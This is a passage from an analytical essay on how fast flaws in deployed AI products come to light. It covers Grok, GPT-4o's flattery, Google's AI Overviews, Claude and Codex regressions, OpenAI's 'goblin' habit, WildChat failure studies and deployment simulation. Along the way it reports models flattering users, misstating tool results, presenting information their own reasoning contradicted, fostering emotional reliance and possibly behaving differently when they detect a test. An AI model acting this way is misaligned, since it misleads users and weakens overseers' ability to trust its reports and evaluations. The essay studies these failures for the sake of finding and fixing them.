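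Of two earlier Grok flaws, one was much easier to notice than the other. In May 2025 the bot answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, which any reader could see were off topic. In February, Grok had been under instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An answer that leaves out some sources looks normal. According to Czopek, users discovered this flaw when they asked Grok to show its "thought process" and found the instruction there.

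### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

Google launched AI Overviews for all US users on 14 May 2024. These are summaries that a language model writes and that appear above ordinary search results. On 22 May an X user posted an overview that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, and a day later another post showed one about how many rocks to eat each day, according to Digital Trends' *Google just broke search* (2024). The glue advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit joke, and the overview about rocks drew on the satirical newspaper The Onion.

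Google first told reporters that these were "isolated examples" from very uncommon queries, as BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* reported. On 30 May, Google published a fuller account in its *AI Overviews* and announced more than a dozen technical changes. These limited the use of satire and forum advice, and stopped overviews from appearing for some kinds of query.

The overviews took eight days to produce a famous failure, compared with hours for Grok, most likely because few queries triggered the flaw. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. Google had tested the feature on samples of typical queries, which contain very few odd ones. A limited trial version had also been running for a year without any comparable uproar, according to the Australian Computer Society. If the trial version had the same flaw, which seems likely but isn't established,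 the flaw was more than a year old when it became famous.

Publicity then made a question that almost nobody had asked popular. Google noticed people typing new, nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* reports a firsthand check confirming that overviews recommended eating one to three rocks a day. Recognition did not lead to an immediate fix, though. On 12 June, *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) still described glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation.

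| | GPT-4o | Grok | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 24–25 April 2025 | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. Pacific | 14 May 2024 |
| First widely shared examples | Within about a day | Within hours, on 8 July | 22 May, after 8 days |
| Company's public response | Reply by Altman on 25 April, general admission on 27 April | About 16 hours after release | Brief statements to the press, then a full account on 30 May |
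| First major repair | New system prompt late on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | Replies switched off after 16 hours | More than a dozen changes announced by 30 May |

### What makes a failure shareable

In all three cases, a single output could convince a stranger that something had gone wrong. This keeps k, the number of reports needed before anyone acts, close to 1. With GPT-4o, only the extreme flattering replies were this convincing.

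People also needed no expertise to judge the outputs. They already knew that glue doesn't belong on pizza, so most people who saw that output noticed the fault.

Other people could try the same prompts and get similar results, at least for a while. A reporter for The Star repeated another user's question, asking ChatGPT whether the reporter was among the smartest and most interesting people alive, and got a milder answer, "one of the most interesting people I know". OpenAI may already have changed the model by then. The answer was still flattering, so the attempt confirmed that ChatGPT flattered users, but not how strongly. Reproduction hardly mattered with Grok, because anyone could read the original posts.

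Humour and shock affect r, the chance that someone who notices a flaw passes it on. Hardly anyone fills in a form to report a slightly wrong answer, but people will post a ridiculous one for fun. Humour and shock also affect how the developer reacts. Willison writes in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* that he had heard companies talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. A company that fears embarrassment will fix the most embarrassing flaws first, and these may not be the most harmful. OpenAI's decision to restore GG fits this pattern, although the loss of maths and coding skills was a real problem too.

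Finally, the behaviour was new. Users become suspicious when a model behaves differently from last week, and the timing suggests that the latest update is the cause. Altman and Musk had each announced improvements just beforehand, which encouraged people to look for differences. Most users knew no earlier version of AI Overviews, but they knew the page of links it replaced, which had never presented advice to eat rocks as Google's own answer.

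This pattern dates back to at least 2016, when Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Users goaded it into praising Hitler within 24 hours, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and Microsoft took it down.

### Faked and selected screenshots

Screenshots are easy to forge. Google said in its post of 30 May that "a very large number of faked screenshots" had circulated alongside the real ones. Some were silly, while others showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. Google said those dangerous overviews had never appeared. One widely shared image showed an overview suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* repeated this example, though it said the AI "appeared to" suggest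 it. Google's denial seems to cover this image.

Google's statement is reasonable evidence that many fake screenshots existed. It is weaker evidence about any particular screenshot, since only Google has the full records and it had good reason to disown the worst examples. Google encouraged people to check doubtful screenshots by running the search themselves, but it had already changed the system by then. Someone who searched and found nothing could not tell whether the screenshot was fake or Google had fixed the flaw.

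A genuine screenshot can mislead too. A user can tell a chatbot to be flattering and then crop out the instruction, or ask the same question many times and post the worst reply. If a model gives an absurd answer one time in 20, someone who asks 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one. People also rarely post the good answers, which the BBC, writing about AI Overviews, called "less funny to share".

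Forged screenshots can also slow the discovery of real flaws. A developer who knows that many screenshots are fake will sensibly ask for more evidence before acting, which raises k even for people whose screenshots are real.

### What famous cases cannot show

Collections of AI incidents have the same biases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news articles and explains why each describes an incident. A collection built this way can't include a flaw that no journalist wrote about. The monitor's entry on the Nazi posts, OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025), includes reports from several outlets.

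It is difficult to tell from flaws reported in the news why some are discovered quickly. Suppose a product has 200 flaws, half of them shareable, and its developer discovers 20 from each half within a week. If journalists write only about the shareable ones, the news coverage will include 20 quick discoveries, all shareable. A reader would conclude that shareability speeds up discovery, although it made no difference in this product.

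Undiscovered flaws also have no discovery date, so any average time to discovery excludes them. For the hypothetical model with 300 flaws, even a complete list of first-year discoveries would give an average of about 47 days. The true average across all 300 is more than nine years.

The two flattering versions of GPT-4o are better evidence, because the product, its users and the type of flaw were the same. But this is only one comparison, and the complaints about the first version affected how people reacted to the second.

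In Google's AI Overviews, ordinary mistakes are far more common than advice to eat rocks, but the rock advice became famous within nine days of the launch. An analysis that The New York Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up, found the overviews accurate about 90% of the time, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so the newspaper estimated that there were tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, though that number is uncertain because many searches don't produce an overview. A screenshot can't show an error rate of one in ten, and Oumi had to check a whole set of answers to measure it.

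## Flaws that ran side by side in one product

Grok, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much a flaw's own properties affected how fast it was discovered. It is easier to tell when several flaws occurred in one product at about the same time, because the company, users and reporting channels were much the same. A developer that investigates such a period may also disclose dull faults that no journalist would have written about.

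Anthropic has published two accounts of this kind, each covering three problems, and OpenAI has described a habit that it could measure over several releases, but both companies chose what to disclose.

### Three faults in Claude, August–September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that the company's engineers introduced in August 2025. All three were in the systems that run Claude rather than in the models themselves, but users saw only worse answers.

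From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers it was preparing for conversations of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. If a user's message went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages would probably go there too, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

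On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty setting to the servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The remaining fault affected how Claude picks its next token. The model calculates a probability for each candidate, and the software chooses at random among the likelier ones. To find these quickly, Anthropic used an approximate method that should have made mistakes only about the least likely candidates. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely candidate. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally masked the bug until engineers removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

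| Fault | Trigger rate | What a user might see | Release | Repair | Days to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers with no distinctive sign | 5 August | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | Unknown | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September | 8 |
| Token selection | Unknown | Worse answers that varied from one attempt to the next | 25–26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9–10 and 17–18 |

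Anthropic fixed the most visible fault fastest. A reader can tell from a single answer that a Thai greeting doesn't belong in it, but an answer from the wrong server looks like the poor answers Claude sometimes gives anyway.

Opus 4.1 seems to have been repaired faster still. On 29 August, Anthropic announced that the model had given degraded answers from 25 August until the early hours of 28 August (notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic*, 2025). Willison put this at 56.5 hours in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. This was probably the same fault that produced the stray characters, because the dates match, although Anthropic described lower intelligence and "malformed responses" rather than foreign characters. The stray characters continued on Sonnet 4 for another five days. Similarly, Anthropic rolled back the token selection change for Haiku 3.5 and only later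 noticed user reports that suggested the same problem in Opus 3. A flaw that affects several models may therefore have to be discovered more than once.

The comparison is less clear than it looks in the table. Complaints began in early August, and by late August there were enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. The stray characters and the token-selection fault appeared at about the time the investigation began, when the misrouting was already about three weeks old. Counting from 29 August, when complaints spiked, Anthropic repaired the stray characters in four days, and the misrouting and the token-selection fault in Haiku in six. Most of the gap between 8 days for the stray characters and 30 for the misrouting may therefore reflect when the investigation began rather than how visible each fault was. Since two of the trigger rates are unknown, the stray characters may also have been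 fixed sooner because they were more common. And the dates are for repair rather than discovery, and repair time depends partly on how easy a fault is to reverse.

The misrouting can also be compared at two different rates, because the fault itself stayed the same. For 24 days the rate was low, and Anthropic could not tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. Then the rate surged, and Anthropic repaired the fault six days later. This fits the earlier formula for background complaints.

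The surge still didn't reveal the cause. Anthropic did not at first connect the new complaints with the traffic change, which had seemed routine. The reports were also hard to reconcile, because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers had very little to examine when someone complained publicly that Claude had become stupid.

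The token selection bug was particularly hard to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the result could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. A 9 September notice in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) apparently refers to this bug and lists Sonnet 4 among the affected models. Eight days later, Anthropic said only that Sonnet 4 could have been affected, because its engineers had never reproduced the bug on that model, though they reversed the change there anyway.

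### Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026

Users of Claude Code complained through much of March and April 2026 that it had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, all in the tool around the model.

| Change | Who it affected | What a user might see | Release | Reversal or fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | People who kept the default setting | Less intelligent work | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
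| Memory fault | People who resumed a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, usage limits running out early | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Brevity instruction | All users of the affected models | Slightly worse code | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons. At the high setting, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort seemed to make Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the program. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

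The lower default hardly counts as a flaw, because Anthropic had knowingly traded some intelligence for speed. The 34 days are therefore how long the company took to change its mind. Some users, though, were unaware of the change. One of them, replying to bcherny, the account of Boris Cherny from the Claude Code team, said he had not known about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work as a result.

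The memory fault was a clearer case. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit. From 26 March, the program was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away, to make resuming the session cheaper and faster. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach.

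This fault led to two sets of complaints that seemed unrelated. Some users said Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. Others were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes users reached their limits sooner because the deletions stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed, so each request took more computation.

Anyone who tried to reproduce the fault in a fresh session would have seen nothing wrong. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder for engineers to investigate. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers often couldn't see it even when they tested the version customers used.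 Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The brevity instruction came with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as reading a file or running a test) and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While still investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

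Anthropic therefore fixed the subtlest of the three problems fastest, because people were already searching for problems. An individual user had almost no chance of confirming the 3% drop. If 3% means percentage points and the model completes about half its tasks, the user would need about 4,300 attempts with each version, according to the earlier formula for comparing two rates, though a test that gives both versions the same tasks may need fewer. If Anthropic had added the same line when nobody was searching, it might have stayed much longer.

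But the evidence against the instruction is weaker than the evidence for the memory fault. Anthropic has not said how large the evaluation was, and a company that runs enough evaluations will sometimes see a drop by chance, though a drop in two models makes that less likely. Withdrawing one line was also easy, so Anthropic didn't need strong proof. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one Reddit user found brevity instructions still in the system prompt after the announced reversal. If that is correct, the end date is less certain.

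### A partly correct explanation

InfoQ reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She concluded that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. She also found that its reasoning had become shallower.

Cherny replied on 6 April, according to vibecodehq. In the copy he posted as bcherny, he pointed to the new effort default, to an earlier change that let the model decide how long to think, and to a display change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. He said the display change did not affect the reasoning itself but had probably distorted the analysis, because stored transcripts no longer showed the reasoning.

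Cherny's reply did not mention the memory fault, which was then 11 days old and which Anthropic fixed four days later. His explanation was partly correct, because the effort default did cause some of the complaints, and that probably made the memory fault harder to notice. A user who followed his advice and raised the effort setting could still have had an assistant that forgot things after a break.

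Laurenzo's analysis also had uncertainties. Cherny answered her claim that thinking depth had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later blamed. According to vibecodehq, she also found that depth varied with the time of day after Anthropic began hiding the reasoning, and took this as a sign that Anthropic was rationing thinking when demand was high. Anthropic has repeatedly denied reducing quality to save computing power. Careful users can therefore be right that a product has got worse without knowing why, and a developer may respond to their theory about the cause while the fault continues.

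Anthropic's early replies also damaged trust. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported that the company had initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and that some users felt "gaslit". Anthropic denied that it had lacked transparency. People who expect a company to dismiss their complaints have less reason to send the detailed ones that engineers need most.

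### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins grew gradually, whereas GPT-4o's flattery increased abruptly with one update. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the investigators to include those words. OpenAI reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

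A single goblin in a metaphor is no evidence of a fault, so the habit was at first visible only as a pattern across many responses. Once somebody had named the words, they were easy to count, which made the habit far easier to measure than a slight change in tone.

OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming, which was reasonable given the evidence it had. The goblins did no obvious harm, and some people found them charming. A percentage increase also doesn't show how common a word is. If the number of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1 in 100,000 before the launch to 2.75 in 100,000 afterwards, that would be a 175% increase, but hardly anyone would notice. OpenAI has not published the underlying rate.

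Mentions of the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest, since (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) is about 78.

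This concentration probably made the habit harder to recognise as a fault. The instructions for Nerdy called for playful language, so its users had reason to think goblins were part of the style, while everyone else rarely encountered them. But it also helped investigators find the cause, because goblins should have spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up a fashion from the internet. OpenAI therefore examined how it had trained the personality, and found that a reward designed to encourage a nerdy style favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

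The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without it. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop, in which some answers that mentioned goblins became examples for later training and made the model more likely to use the word. The company retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had because its training started before OpenAI found the cause. Investigators also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", so the two words OpenAI first counted were only part of the habit.

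When employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, they noticed the goblins immediately. They had the advantage of knowing about them already.

### Complaints that never stop

Users complain steadily even when there is no new flaw, and these background complaints delayed both of Anthropic's diagnoses. In 2025 and again in 2026, the company found it hard to distinguish early reports from normal variation in user feedback.

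In an early 2026 Hacker News discussion, copied on frontpage, someone who runs an unrelated consumer product based on language models said that heavy users always report that the model is getting worse, even when all his statistics show otherwise. Some have honest reasons. Their conversations may have grown longer, which makes models less reliable, or they may be giving the same instruction for a project that has become more complicated. He also said that he had announced improvements several times before they were live, and users had immediately praised him for restoring the lost performance. This is one anonymous person's experience, but it suggests why a developer might distrust both complaints and reports that a repair has worked.

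Willison found it notable that Anthropic admitted the fault in Opus 4.1 in August 2025, because complaints about degraded quality often turn out to be unfounded. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that two months of complaints about Claude Code had turned out to be "grounded in real problems".

Complaints can also have many small causes. After OpenAI launched a new model for Codex in September 2025, users said increasingly often that Codex had got worse, although neither the team's own use nor its main product statistics showed an obvious decline. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week, and Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex was also summarising long conversations more often to save space,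 and its accuracy fell with each summary. In rare cases, it deleted and recreated files when an edit failed.

One of the smaller faults resembled Claude's stray characters. A bug in how Codex chose tokens sometimes made it switch languages mid-sentence, and OpenAI estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had reported these switches, but the engineers first found the bug in the software and only later matched it to the reports. Even a striking symptom can get lost among hundreds of vaguer complaints and become useful evidence only after someone finds a cause that would explain it.

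Outside measurements can be too imprecise to confirm a small drop in performance. MarginLab, which tracks Claude Code's performance, was reporting a drop of about 4% over a month at the time of the discussion on frontpage. It ran 50 programming tasks once a day, and a single day's result had to differ by about 14 percentage points to count as significant. A co-creator of SWE-bench, the family of tests that MarginLab used, recommended running 300 tasks five to ten times a day. Even 3,000 attempts would leave a margin of error of nearly two points, so one day's results might not reliably show a 3% drop.

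Readers who see different measurements might also reach opposite conclusions about whether anything is wrong. Nolan reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Another company, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tests, against 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. The two companies measured different things, and Veracode was comparing models rather than looking for a change in Claude Code.

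Asking the model to explain itself is even less reliable. In a later wave of complaints, users accused Claude of sabotaging some of their work, and some cited its apologies as evidence. According to РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, start-up founder Drew Breunig pointed out that a model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right. Anthropic denied deliberate sabotage and blamed mistakes and excessive caution.

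### What searching changed

The investigators mostly worked on attaching missing details to complaints. A report that Codex seems worse is hard to use, but thousands of reports that include the software version and hardware can show that one group of machines is failing more often. OpenAI therefore changed the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a conversation to the hardware that handled it. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, according to Tibo. They also looked for links between users' continued use of Codex and details such as the time of day, operating system and subscription type.

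OpenAI could explain the goblins with the same approach because it could see which personality had produced each response. Anthropic might have found Claude's misrouting sooner this way if it had been able to compare complaints by server. The missing detail for the memory fault was how long a session had been idle, which a user would have had little reason to mention.

Employees looking for a flaw also had to use the same version of the product as customers. Those who test an unreleased version, however skilled and motivated, are unlikely to encounter a flaw that exists only in the public one. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on for some people and off for others, to reduce the number of possible causes. Six months later, Anthropic promised that more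 of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

Better tools also helped. Anthropic asked two of its models to review the code change that had caused the memory fault. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. This was only one bug, and Anthropic already knew which change was faulty, so the result doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 would find such a fault among thousands of ordinary changes or how many false alarms it would raise.

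Search effort can therefore outweigh the properties that make a flaw slow to discover, but only if the search covers the right conditions. Codex provides a counterexample. A change to its security protections reached users on 1 October 2025, and every release version ran the new code at startup. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch says he traced a fault to this change and reported it on 8 January 2026, with instructions to reproduce it and measurements of its effect. That was 99 days after the release and 69 days after OpenAI published the results of its investigation.

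OpenAI's engineers had evaluated every release from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first with the fault, and found equal performance across a number of tests. This account comes from the person who discovered the fault, so he has some interest in presenting the discovery as important. But he links to the public report and to OpenAI's repair, which anyone can check.

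## What large samples of real conversations show

Most of the investigations at Anthropic and OpenAI began with complaints, which can't show how many failures users don't complain about. To measure that, researchers have to sample conversations whether or not anyone objected, and then judge the answers independently of the users.

### A count of failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest.

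Language models labelled the conversations in two stages, because checking a single one properly might require a person to debug unfamiliar code or look up obscure pop culture. First, three models separately marked which of 63 signals each conversation contained. Fifty signals described the AI's behaviour, such as accepting a correction, and 13 described the user's, such as expressing frustration. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of these signals, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether something had gone wrong. It classed a failure as visible if the user openly reacted to it, such as by complaining or correcting the AI, and as invisible if the user gave no overt sign of a problem.

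| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
| Total | 62,557 | 100% |

A developer who searched these conversations only for complaints and corrections would have missed about four failures in five.

However, 63% of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. A user who never writes again can't object in the transcript, so a failure in such a conversation is invisible almost by definition. In conversations where the user wrote more than once, 50% of failures were invisible, which is a better guide to how people react when they continue.

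### Why users said nothing

The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user abandons the conversation after a poor answer without explaining why. The next was the silent mismatch, in which the model's answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that neither side mentions the mismatch. For example, someone who wants a refund for a lost parcel might get a polished letter for tracing the parcel instead. The third was the confidence trap, in which the user accepts a wrong answer that the model gives with complete confidence. The models often supported these errors with real-sounding sources and very specific details. Each of the three patterns appeared in more conversations than visible failure did, and one conversation could contain several.

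The patterns probably have different causes. Users miss a confidence trap because they can't easily check the answer, and a silent mismatch because nothing about the answer looks wrong. By contrast, a user who walks away may have spotted the fault at once and decided that trying to correct the chatbot wasn't worth the time.

Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failure. Potts and Sudhof measured association by comparing how often two labels occurred together with how often they would have by chance. They suggest the reason is that programmers can check the answers and tend to object to bad ones. This is plausible, because faulty code often produces an error message that the user can paste into the chat. Creative writing had the strongest association with the silent mismatch, and a disappointing answer in that subject rarely comes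 with proof that anything is wrong.

This is the best evidence so far that verifiability affects whether users object, but Potts and Sudhof did not test that explanation directly. Programmers may have longer conversations, which would give them more chances to complain. The measure can also exaggerate small differences, and the contrasts between subjects were weaker when they looked at plain proportions.

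### How much the silence proves

An invisible failure is one the user didn't mention, though they may have noticed it. People who notice a bad answer can fix it themselves, start a new conversation, or ask a colleague, and the transcript looks the same in each case. If the labels are right, users noticed at least 12% of the failures, or 21% including the mixed cases, and possibly far more. This leaves a wide range for s, the chance of noticing in the earlier formula. Transcripts can't narrow that range, but an experiment with planted errors could.

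The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 agreed on 94% of cases when both worked from the signal reports, but on only 86% when both read the conversations directly. Potts and Sudhof chose the reports for this reason, but two models that read the same summary are likely to agree more often even if the summary is wrong. Agreement shows that the procedure is consistent, but showing that it is accurate would require a large set of human judgements.

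A strict labeller would also inflate the invisible share. The 63% failure rate is high enough that the count probably includes many minor shortcomings, which people are least likely to complain about. If half of the invisible failures were too minor for a reasonable user to mind, visible failures would make up about 20% of the remainder instead of 12%. Many of the failures may also have been known limitations rather than new flaws.

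### Newer models answering old questions

WildChat's users were mostly talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof checked whether their results still applied to newer models. They had four of these, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the user messages from 2,000 conversations in which the user wrote only once. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the new ones, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

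The improvement is probably real, although Opus 4.6 graded some of its own answers and may have missed errors that it was also prone to make. The result about invisibility is much weaker, because no user saw the new answers and so nobody could have complained about them. The walkaway was still one of the three most common patterns, even though no user could have walked away.

Potts and Sudhof compared the original answers with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cases of drifting off topic fell from 74 to none, and cases of repetition from seven to none. Silent assumptions fell by only 37%, and cases where the model went ahead without asking for clarification fell by 45%. Readers easily notice when a model drifts off topic or repeats itself, but a silent assumption is much harder to spot. This difference is what we would expect if developers hear about the noticeable faults first and fix them.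 But those faults may simply be easier to train away, and newer models may also be better at following a conversation for reasons unrelated to complaints.

Some signals became more common, including cases labelled as an AI malfunction, which rose from 30 to 69. Sonnet also gave users more than they had asked for in 27.9% of cases, compared with 17.2% for the original answers. Longer answers give a reader more to check, which may make the remaining errors harder to find.

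### Which users object

Some users object far more readily than others. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled 1,000 English conversations a month from a larger edition of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. A language model rated how skilfully the user worked with the AI in each conversation. The failure labels came from the same two-stage procedure as before.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
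|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Conversations in which the user worked collaboratively with the AI | Under 1% | 93% |
| Average complexity of the task, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Fluent users had more failures, probably in part because they attempted harder tasks. They also questioned the answers and asked for changes, which gave the labelling models more evidence that something had gone wrong. A beginner who accepted a wrong answer left no such evidence, so the real gap in failure rates may be smaller than the table shows.

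Multiplying the first two rows gives about 38 visible failures per 100 conversations for highly fluent users and about three for the least fluent. Highly fluent users were rare throughout the period, but if they accounted for 5% of conversations and the least fluent for 50%, the highly fluent users would still produce more visible failures in total.

This affects which flaws people discover. Many users who encounter a flaw in debugging help will argue with the model, while those who encounter a flaw in short answers about visa rules may mostly accept the first reply. The visa flaw could affect more people and still draw fewer objections. Potts and Sudhof also found that most of the growth was among less fluent users. If that is true of chatbots in general, the number of useful reports will grow more slowly than the number of conversations.

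However, the link between fluency and visible failure is partly circular. The model rated fluency on behaviour such as repeatedly refining answers, and passive acceptance was the strongest sign of low fluency. Users who object are therefore more likely to be rated fluent. The study shows that a minority of conversations contain most of the pushback per failure, but not that training people to use AI would make them discover more flaws. The ratings also describe conversations, not people, so the same person could be rated fluent when discussing a contract and not when asking for dinner ideas.

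Public samples can also overrepresent a few kinds of conversation. About 16% of the conversations in this one used variations of a single image-generation prompt that had gone viral in 2023, and another 6% came from what appears to have been an automated character in a game's chat group. Potts and Sudhof removed both groups from their main analysis. Leaving them in would skew averages calculated from the sample.

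### Replaying real traffic before a release

Developers can review current conversations from their own products, which are far more representative than WildChat, and use them to look for flaws before users encounter them. In the method described earlier, which Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, a new model writes fresh replies to a random sample of recent user messages. The researchers use these replies to forecast how often known kinds of misbehaviour will occur, and run an automated audit of them to search for kinds that nobody has described before. After the release, they count the known kinds in real conversations and compare the rates with their forecasts.

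OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The median forecast of how often a behavior would occur was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

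The method also did better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Among 13 cases in which the rate of some prohibited content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. This makes sense, since testers choose the difficult prompts because earlier models handled them badly, not because they represent what people will ask the next model.

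The forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were. These rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what its tools had returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicated otherwise | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
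| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |

The first row is the most encouraging. The rate of false claims about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. Users would have struggled to notice these claims because they usually can't see everything a tool returns. But the simulation missed the rise in emotional reliance, a fault that may please the users it affects and harm them later.

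OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot of the method that OpenAI ran before releasing the model. The forecasts in the table came later. Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after the release, then committed to new forecasts in April, before they looked at the real results. That protects against tuning the forecasts to fit the results, but it isn't quite the same as predicting a model's behaviour before its release.

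Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was about 99% or higher. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its flaw is context-specific, and conventional tests are poorly suited to finding it.

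### What a replay will miss

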